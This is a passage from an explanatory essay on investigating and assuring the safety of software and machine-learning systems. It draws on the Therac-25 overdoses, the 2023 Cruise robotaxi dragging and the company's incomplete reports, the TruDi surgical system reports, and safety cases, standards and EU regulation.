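Which effect is larger depends on how soon somebody notices a bad update and how much harm it does before then. Fleets handle frequent, mostly harmless faults best, because a few minor incidents on a few cars lead to a repair for every car. The worst case is a rare, deadly fault, which can pass through every stage of a release unnoticed and reach the whole fleet before it causes its first accident.

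Companies can usually release an update at once if it only restricts what their vehicles do, as Waymo's suspension of freeway driving did in November 2026. They should release in stages any update that changes how the vehicles drive. Restrictions can also be dangerous, however. An update that made every car stop whenever it was uncertain would make some cars stop on railway crossings.

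## Reporting and investigating incidents

A company can fix only the faults it hears about and takes seriously. In 1985 and 1986, staff at three hospitals asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could have overdosed a patient, and AECL told them it could not.

### What AECL told the hospitals

In June 1985, Tim Still, the physicist at Kennestone, came close to identifying the cause of the accident there. According to Leveson and Turner, he asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could deliver electrons without the scanning that spreads the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not.

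| Date | Hospital | AECL's answer | Earlier warnings to AECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Kennestone | The machine cannot deliver an unspread beam | None known |
| 24 February 1986 | Yakima | No malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury, and there have apparently been no similar cases | The Hamilton injury and the Kennestone patient's lawsuit |
| March 1986 | Tyler | An overdose is impossible, and AECL knows of no accidents | The same two, and Yakima's letter |

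According to Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist who later found the editing fault, AECL staff told him there had been no accidents at all. AECL had blamed the Hamilton overdose on a switch that it had since modified, so its staff may honestly have thought the later injuries were unrelated, but that does not explain why they denied that there had been any accidents.

AECL's quality assurance manager later wrote that the company first heard of the Kennestone accident when it received the lawsuit in March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions." The patient had filed the suit in November 1985, and Still said AECL received official notice that month. FDA investigators found that AECL had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents.

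Other hospitals had little chance of connecting the accidents. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL wrote to four American users and told them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. US rules required only manufacturers and importers to report injuries, so Kennestone had no duty to report its accident. The FDA apparently did not learn of it until after the Tyler accidents, which it first heard about from the Texas health department.

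### The users' group and the 1990 law

The hospitals eventually began to discuss the machine's safety with each other. In August 1986 its users held their first meeting at a conference of medical physicists, where all of them complained about the lack of information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. Several hospitals had already added their own safety devices. The Vancouver clinic had an interlock that checked the electron gun's current. AECL called this interlock redundant, but the users disagreed. In the group's autumn newsletter, Still listed eight problems with his machine and asked whether its safety relied too much on software interlocks, and a few months later one of these interlocks failed at Yakima.

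The second meeting, in March 1987, brought together AECL, all the users, and American and Canadian regulators. A Canadian official said that the group agreed in one day on what to change, after months of letters between AECL and the FDA. The users wrote a ranked list of modifications, and AECL included three of their hardware requests in its final plan. Leveson and Turner conclude that the users drove the repair of the Therac-25.

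In 1989, the head of the government's audit office testified that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress changed the law in 1990 to make hospitals report incidents to the manufacturer and the FDA.

The new duty would probably have helped at Kennestone, where Tim Still suspected the machine. It would have helped less at Yakima, because staff report a device only if they think it may be responsible, and AECL had persuaded the staff there that the Therac-25 was not.

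### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) later published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which was working for both companies, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent reconstructed the accident from the car's recordings:

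| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders an immediate stop |
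| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver probably could not have either. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put.

The car moved off because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but instead it tried to pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic. Just before the impact, the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop.

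### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging by the time the company met regulators the next morning. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and answer questions, but its presenters were not to mention the dragging unless somebody asked. At the meeting with NHTSA, the connection was poor, and the employee showing the video paused it at the impact and never resumed. California's DMV says that Cruise did not show it the dragging. Most of the Cruise staff at that meeting remember playing the full video, but one agrees with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer did not establish which account is correct. The city's police, fire and transport agencies saw the full video that day.

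NHTSA received a copy of the full video that afternoon, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written report, even though the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the first draft, and the senior staff who reviewed it did not add the dragging. Cruise reported nothing new in its ten-day update. It first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed for a fuller account.

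Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The company was also slow to use its own evidence. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff waited until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had uploaded. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise did not interview the remote staff who had monitored the car for more than a week. Leveson had warned in 2017 that companies' difficulty was no longer collecting data but turning it into information, though she meant trends over many trips rather than evidence from a single accident.

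The consequences were severe:

- On 24 October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, as California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced.
- Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).
- It recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reports.
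- In September 2024 it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It also added missing details to its reports on four other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries.
- In November 2024 it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 and accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the terms.

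Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Ten months later, however, the company accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, statement by the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco, 2024). Because Cruise settled, no court tested the evidence about intent.

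The law firm's report has other limits. Its investigators did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024) notes that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Even so, the report is highly critical of the company that paid for it, and its account of the main facts about the written reports matches the government's.

### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system now used machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found eight reports about TruDi in the FDA's files from about three years before the change, one of which described an injury, and at least 100 from afterwards. At least ten people were injured between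 late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed an instrument in the wrong place. Fluid leaked from around one patient's brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two others had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. Between them, the suits allege that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the change and that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" linking TruDi or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, and a court order keeps some of the supporting records secret. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence against TruDi than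 two from unrelated hospitals would be.

The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the learned component made the system more dangerous. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed, and Reuters gives no count of operations. Publicity could also increase reporting. If hospitals went from reporting one incident in 100 to reporting two, the number of reports would double even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that it removes trade secrets from them, and that several may describe one event.

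It is also unclear how the learned component could have caused the alleged errors. Acclarent said the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The injury reports mostly concern the instrument's position, which may come from a different part of the system.

Sometimes only the manufacturer can tell what a report means. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors that use a learned model had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and said its device had missed only one, and that some of the others were problems with displaying data. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, so outsiders have to take its word, as the staff at Yakima had to take AECL's word about the Therac-25.

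### What an investigator needs from a learned system

Leveson and Turner point out that, without a record of what happened inside the machine, engineers can always blame a software error on a brief hardware failure. A sensor may have given a wrong reading, the program may have sent a wrong command, or a motor may have failed to carry out a correct one, and afterwards all three look alike. This is how AECL came to blame the switch at Hamilton. When the users asked for a printed record of the machine's actions, AECL replied that the computer did not have enough memory.

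Modern vehicles record far more. For a learned system, an investigator needs at least four kinds of record:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Example from the Cruise accident |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the machine could have detected | A side camera showed the woman's legs until the car stopped for good |
| Intermediate results and commands | Where the error entered the control loop | The software placed her beside the car |
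| Exact versions of the model, other software and map | Whether the same inputs produce the same behaviour again | The map had the wrong label for the lane's edge |
| Training data and labels | Whether developers had prepared the model for such a scene | Whether it had learned from images of people lying in the road |

The company must save the software versions at once, because its next update may replace them. Exponent had frame-by-frame records and found that the most obvious perception failure had not caused the dragging. The software had repeatedly lost track of the woman and failed to classify her, but after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. An investigator with only the list of classifications might have blamed the wrong part.

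### What replay can and cannot show

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software. They first run it unchanged to check that the error happens again. If it doesn't, something is missing from the record, such as the exact timing of messages or data the software kept from earlier frames. They then change one factor at a time.

Exponent's account implies what such tests should show for the second movement of the Cruise car:

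| Where the software places the woman | Map label | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the car | Wrong | The car moves off |
| In front of the car | Wrong | It stays where it is |
| Beside the car | Correct | It probably stays where it is |
| In front of the car | Correct | It stays where it is |

Exponent called the first error the root cause and the second a contributing factor, but correcting either would probably have prevented the dragging, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate. The map label error may have been easier to find in advance, because engineers can check a map without waiting for an accident.

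Changing one factor at a time can mislead engineers when either of two errors is enough to cause the accident. Correcting only one error doesn't prevent the accident, so neither appears to be a cause. Engineers have to correct both together to see their effect.

Some software behaves slightly differently on each run. If engineers correct a suspected cause and the error does not return in 20 replays, it could still occur in up to about 14 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence.

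Replay becomes less reliable once the machine acts differently from how it did in the incident. If the corrected software brakes a second earlier, the remaining recorded images show the road from places the car would not have reached. A simulator then has to generate the rest of the scene, which may not be realistic.

Replay also cannot fully explain why a model made an error. If engineers edit the recording so that the woman is upright, and the model now tracks her, they have learned that her posture mattered, provided that the edit did not change anything else the model responds to. They still don't know why training left this weakness. The training data may suggest a reason, such as a shortage of pictures of people falling. Engineers can test that explanation by adding more of these pictures and retraining the model, but retraining also changes the model's other responses, so a better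 result would not prove that the shortage caused the error.

If TruDi saved its data from an operation, engineers could replay them with the learned component on and off. This comparison would reveal more about whether the component caused an error than another hundred incident reports would. If the system shows the instrument in the same wrong place both times, the learned component did not cause that error. If it shows the right place only with the component off, the patients' lawyers have much stronger evidence that the component was responsible.

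### Reporting duties

Rules on reporting differ mainly in who must report and how quickly:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, April 2023 version | Companies that make or operate automated vehicles | One day for specified crashes, with an update on the tenth day |
| The same order, June 2025 version | The same companies | Five days for the most serious crashes |
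| FDA rules for medical devices | Manufacturers | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed |
| FDA rules for medical devices | Hospitals | Ten working days for deaths and serious injuries |
| EU medical device regulation of 2017 | Manufacturers | 15 days for serious incidents, ten for a death, two for a serious threat to public health |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for such systems.

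A short deadline does not guarantee a complete report. Cruise filed within a day but left out the dragging, the most important fact. A company describing its own accident has a motive to leave things out, so it helps if somebody else reports too. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency, much as the FDA first heard about Tyler from Texas officials. Hospitals now provide a second source of reports on medical devices, but a driverless car has no operator on board who could do the same.

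After the accident, NHTSA required Cruise to report additional information regularly for at least two years: how many miles its cars drove in each area, important software updates, and the traffic violations it knew of, whether or not the police had issued a citation. A regulator can use these figures to calculate rates, such as violations per mile, and check whether they changed after an update.

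Secrecy limits what others can learn from a report. Even Exponent's published analysis redacts the car's software version and much of how it detects collisions, so engineers at other companies cannot easily check whether their own cars share the weakness. Leveson and Turner describe a stricter US Air Force requirement that suppliers of space systems give users a record of safety-related failures, including those of similar equipment on earlier missions, and of what they did to prevent a repeat. They considered the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments require similar information from every manufacturer. Companies would then have less reason to fear that disclosing an accident would help their competitors.

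## Safety cases, standards and legal approval

When hospitals asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could overdose a patient, AECL answered without giving its reasoning. A safety case puts that reasoning in writing before a machine goes into use, so that others can check it for mistakes. Standards specify what the reasoning should cover, and the law determines whom the manufacturer must convince before selling the machine.

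### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the basic parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car can stop within 15 metres". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test record. An argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones that the evidence can support directly.

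Many engineers now record doubts, also called defeaters, in their safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a doubt can concern any claim, argument or piece of evidence in the case. Before the case is finished, the engineers must either refute each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk. They keep refuted doubts on file because a later reviewer may have the same worry.

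### A safety case for the Therac-25

Take the claim that an X-ray-strength beam cannot reach a patient without the flattening filter. AECL did not set out its analysis in this form, so the following is a reconstruction:

```
CLAIM: A beam at X-ray current cannot reach a patient
       unless the flattening filter is in its path

  ARGUMENT: The filter sits on the turntable, so it is enough
            to keep the beam off in every other position

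  ├── 1. In the X-ray position, the filter covers the whole beam
  ├── 2. The machine measures the turntable's true position
  └── 3. At X-ray current, the machine keeps the beam off
         in every other position
```

If the three smaller claims are true, the main claim must be true as well. The weakness lies in the evidence:

| Claim | Evidence AECL could have offered | Doubt a reviewer could have recorded | What the accidents and repairs revealed |
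|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filter covers the beam | Drawings and dose measurements | Could someone fit the filter wrongly? | No known failure |
| 2. True position | Three switches and a position code | What if one switch gives a wrong reading? | One wrong bit could make the position ambiguous |
| 3. Beam stays off | Years of use, and a tiny probability in the fault tree | Which part of the machine compares the current with the position, and does it do so every time? | Apparently none did at Tyler, and at Yakima the program skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass |

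A reviewer who asked which part of the machine made the comparison, and got no answer, could have rejected the third claim without finding either software fault.

The case also exposes a gap in the 1987 repairs. The new turntable interlock did not cover the electron position, where the turntable stood at Tyler, and the single-pulse circuit stopped the beam only after one excessive pulse. With these devices alone, the claim would still be false as worded, and the engineers would have to change it to "no more than one pulse can reach a patient" and add a measurement showing that one pulse does little harm.

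### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Now suppose that a learned component detects pedestrians for a car that drives at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h) on city streets without ice. The claim is that the car detects any pedestrian in its path early enough to stop. The numbers here are invented:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 20 metres is early enough | The car stops in 13.3 metres on a dry road and 17.5 on a wet one | What if it meets ice, where it might need 30 metres? |
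| The data represent the pedestrians the car will meet | Counts by age, posture, clothing and lighting | Who is missing, such as people in wheelchairs or lying in the road? |
| The detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 at that distance | 30,000 test pedestrians without a miss | Did the developers tune the model on the same streets? |
| The car brakes for every pedestrian the detector reports | Tests of the detector and planner together | Does the planner discard reports with low confidence? |
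| The car drives only in the stated conditions | A map, weather limits and a temperature sensor | Can it recognise a single icy street? |

For the Therac-25, a simple circuit could make the third claim true, and an engineer could check that circuit completely. The detector has no such part, so its safety case depends on generalising from 30,000 test pedestrians to everyone the car will ever meet. However many tests the engineers run, that generalisation remains a judgement.

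Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as the step from "something measured to something useful". For conventional software, engineers can often cite an accepted theory to support this step. For example, one kind of test that exercises every decision in a program supports the conclusion that the program contains no unreachable code. For learned components, Bloomfield and Rushby find no theory that supports the step with a quantified level of confidence.

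More informative detector output would make some of the doubts easier to investigate. Zheng and colleagues want a detector that outputs the label "pedestrian" to also report where and for how long the detection is valid, and under what conditions it should be reliable. The planner could then distinguish a current detection from one that is half a second old.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Engineers writing such a case for the first time need to know what evidence to collect and when. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, divides the work into six stages, each ending with a section of the safety case.

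| Stage | What the engineers do | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Take the safety requirements of the whole machine and decide which apply to the learned component | Detect pedestrians early enough for the car to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Report them at 20 metres, in rain and low sun as well |
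| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check separate data for development and verification | Set minimum numbers of children, wheelchair users and half-hidden people |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, test it and record the reasons for design choices | Explain why a larger network was worth its slower response |
| 5. Verification | Have people independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have not used | Test on streets that played no part in training |
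| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the machine, test the two together and plan for its errors | Run it on the car's own computer and cameras |

The third stage of AMLAS requires a written specification of the data. A reviewer can compare it with the people on a real street and notice, for example, that it leaves out wheelchair users. The specification therefore gives people a requirement they can read and dispute, which partly replaces what is lost through training.

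AMLAS has three important limits. First, it takes the machine's safety requirements as given, so it cannot correct a hazard analysis that overlooked something. York later published a companion method for the whole system. Second, AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, so it fits a pedestrian detector better than a robot trained by trial and error. Third, it provides the structure for an argument but does not specify how good the evidence has to be.

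### How much the evidence adds

Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to support a judgement of how safe the machine is and a separate judgement of how confident people can be in that assessment. A claim of one failure in a million hours is of little use if the reviewer thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right.

To judge a piece of evidence, they ask how much it should change someone's mind, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. By Bayes' theorem,

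odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

Tyler treated 500 patients with the Therac-25 before the first overdose there. A machine that overdoses one patient in 1,000 would produce such a clean record about 61 percent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰), while a safe machine would always produce one. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who started out 50 percent confident that the machine was safe should have been only about 62 percent confident after those 500 patients.

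An engineer could instead test the interlock directly by putting the turntable in the wrong position and commanding the beam to fire. If a machine without a working interlock would pass only one time in 100, a pass should raise the same person's confidence from 50 to about 99 percent. The test takes minutes, whereas the clean record took two years. But the test covers only one hazard, and a clean record gives a little evidence about all of them.

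Confidence also shrinks as an argument gets longer. If the reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the three smaller claims about the filter, the doubts could add up to 15 percent, leaving at least 85 percent confidence in the main claim. The reviewer would need about 98.3 percent confidence in each smaller claim to guarantee 95 percent in the main one. This calculation is safer than multiplying the probabilities because it does not assume that the claims are independent, but it may guarantee almost no confidence in the main claim of a case with 50 smaller claims.

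Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design that removes the need to estimate how likely an accident is. Their example is the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The argument that the core contains too little fissile material to explode this way is much stronger than an estimate that such an explosion is unlikely. The equivalent for a small delivery robot would be to make it too light and slow to injure anyone seriously.

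They also describe three ways assurance of AI might go wrong: it may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its conclusions. They wrote mainly about company safety frameworks for the most advanced general-purpose models. The frameworks they examined relied on weak methods, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model, and did not mention guards or defence in depth.

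The first of these dangers is familiar from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. They attribute all the failures to the requirements themselves, citing the 737 MAX as an extreme example. They don't list the accidents, but their account agrees with Leveson's. If they are right, much of the effort in a safety case for a learned component should go into the hazard analysis and requirements, even though the network is the newest and least understood part.

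### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A traditional safety case can stay much the same for years because the machine changes little. Lee and colleagues point out that a company that builds on another company's AI model may not control when the model changes. They propose connecting each claim in the safety case to current measurements and rechecking the case after every update. Developers would use one software tool to build the case, an independent body would use another to check it, and a registry would store each approved version.

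Their worked example is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it gives no evidence about physical machines. Bloomfield and Rushby also see a need for faster updates. They took part in a US defence research programme that stored evidence as linked data instead of documents. They report that more automation is feasible but some of the tools are still immature.

To apply this principle to the pedestrian detector, suppose that a fleet passes 50,000 pedestrians a week. If the claim of no more than one miss in 10,000 is true, engineers should expect at most five misses in that time. If they count 12 in one week, the probability of a count that high under the claim is about 0.5 percent, and they should treat the claim as refuted until they find another explanation.

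Counting the misses is harder. If a pedestrian was in plain view at 20 metres but the car detected them only at 12, the late detection reveals the miss. If the car never detects a pedestrian, the miss isn't counted unless another sensor or a person reports it. The measured rate is therefore a minimum, and a low count is weaker evidence for the claim than a high count is against it.

After the developer retrains the detector, the hazard analysis and braking tests still apply. The old detector's test results, including those from tests with the planner, do not automatically apply to the new one. A good safety case records these dependencies so engineers can see what they must repeat. It should also state in advance which result would require taking the cars off the road, because that decision is harder to make once the service is earning money.

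### What the standards require

Several standards cover parts of this work. They differ mainly in the kind of failure they address:

| Standard | Subject | What it means for a learned component | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition (2010) | Malfunctions of electronic safety systems in any industry | Its software methods assume written requirements and code | Whether other methods give equal confidence |
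| ISO 26262, second edition (2018) | Malfunctions in road vehicles | The component goes through the same process as other software | How to apply methods for code to trained numbers |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm without a malfunction | Engineers search for conditions in which its performance is insufficient | How long to search, and how much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Developers set safety requirements for the model and its data and argue that it meets them | Which measures and thresholds to use |
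| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | Safety cases for driverless vehicles | The case must address a long list of topics, including training data, and an independent assessor checks it | Whether the vehicle is safe enough |

IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. At the highest, a system in continuous use must have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. At every level except the lowest, the 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments because the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those in conventional standards. It notes that there are no generally agreed norms for such arguments.

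ISO 26262 has a similar difficulty with neural networks. For the most critical functions, it highly recommends tests that exercise every condition in the program's decisions. Such tests reveal a lot about ordinary code, but a typical neural network runs the same few operations for every image. One photograph of an empty road can therefore exercise nearly all the code and show almost nothing about how the network handles pedestrians.

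ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when a system works as built, a gap that matters more for learned components. A detector that fails to recognise a person in an unusual posture may be running as its developers intended. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software was not designed to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Under the standard, engineers try to find such situations, reduce the harm from the known ones, and give reasons for believing that few unknown ones remain. The last task is the hardest, and the standard cannot supply a number that would settle whether few remain.

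ISO/PAS 8800 applies both approaches to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. UL 4600 lets engineers choose their methods but requires them to explain why they left out any listed topic that applies to their vehicle. It also requires indicators, measured during operation, that show when a claim in the safety case has become false.

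The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint aviation standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft concentrates on models that finish learning before the aircraft flies and do not change in use. This excludes some of the most difficult systems but suits an industry that approves fixed designs. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a particular aircraft. A general-purpose model is not tied to a particular aircraft, so its developer cannot do a complete hazard analysis for it.

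### How machines reach the market

AECL brought the Therac-25 to the American market under a 1976 law that let a manufacturer notify the FDA that its new device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA did not test the machine. The comparison made sense for the parts that had stayed the same, but AECL had removed the hardware interlocks that had made the older machines' software tolerable. Most medical devices with AI now enter the US market through the modern version of this route. It can work well when reviewers concentrate on design differences, but they can miss these differences when the devices have a similar purpose.

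American carmakers don't need approval before they sell a car. NHTSA explains that it sets performance requirements and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them, subject to later checks. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. When commercial service began in September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to the NHTSA document, the agency will examine the technical data behind the certification and how far it relied on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car.

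That last question shows how much self-certification leaves to the manufacturer's judgment. A rule about brake pedals could mean that every car needs one, or only that any pedal fitted must work in a certain way. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that regulators were already rushing to rewrite the outdated rules. The query is not a finding that Tesla broke those rules. Even full compliance would reveal little about the learned components, because the standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags and do not assess how well software drives in city traffic.

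The European Union's new Machinery Regulation always requires an outside assessment for six categories of machinery, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. Two of them concern safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether that wording includes a model that stops learning before sale. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that it may, if training has enabled the model to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading, but a narrow one would exempt many of the machine-learning components now in use.

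The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them and changed how they apply to machinery:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, according to Murphy (2026), in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* |
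| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses of AI, including safety components of critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |

A future radiotherapy machine with a learned safety component would fall directly under the AI Act, while a factory robot would face similar requirements through machinery law. Cars and aircraft have their own EU legislation, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

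The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people or property. That exception is essential because the Therac-25's data-entry routine had no safety purpose, yet its failure killed two patients. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

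Under the AI Act, manufacturers can keep selling a type of high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly. The regulation does not settle whether retraining is a significant change. A strict reading would discourage useful updates, but under a loose one a model could change completely over several years without a new assessment.

### Criticisms and replies

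Leveson has long objected that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because an engineer who has to argue that a machine is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have the engineer look for ways it could be dangerous instead. Bloomfield and Rushby also name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They recommend recording doubts and writing counter-cases, in which someone argues that the machine is unsafe. These should help if the people who raise the doubts are independent and have enough time. A team that writes its own doubts can choose ones it already knows how to refute.

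The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how badly a safety case can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and the work became a paperwork exercise. Defenders of safety cases reply that this was a bad one and that a good one might have exposed the danger. That may be true, but a method that depends on unusually careful people needs a safeguard, such as a reviewer with the power to reject the case.

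Another criticism is that the companies subject to standards help to write them. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act, so the committees that write the standards largely determine what a general phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" means in practice. The committees have also been slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

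The usual reply is that few people outside industry have the necessary knowledge. The IET guide's contributors came from companies such as Thales, IBM and Dyson, but also included former nuclear and workplace safety inspectors. This mix reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because companies can usually pay more people to attend meetings than anyone else can. Regulators can limit the damage by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and letting the committees decide how to measure it.

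More broadly, Leveson complains that engineers spend too much effort on showing that a finished machine is safe and too little on designing it safely. A simple circuit would have made the original Therac-25 much safer, which no document could have done. Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree, since they want engineers to add guards and simplify the design when the evidence is too weak. Writing a safety case competes with design work for time and money, but writing it early can improve the design. An engineer who cannot support the third claim about the filter before the machine is built can add the circuit cheaply.

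There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain introduced them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. It has had no offshore disaster on that scale since, but inspection, equipment and working practices changed too. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) reviewed more than 50 sources for NASA and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the benefits of safety cases. Such a study can establish why engineers find them useful, but not how many accidents they prevent.

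Commercial aviation achieved its excellent safety record mainly through detailed standards for developing and checking software, without requiring a single written safety case for each aircraft. Those standards work because engineers can specify what the software should do and check that it does so. When nobody can write a full specification, as with a pedestrian detector, following a prescribed process gives much weaker grounds for confidence, and the manufacturer has to explain why its evidence is enough.
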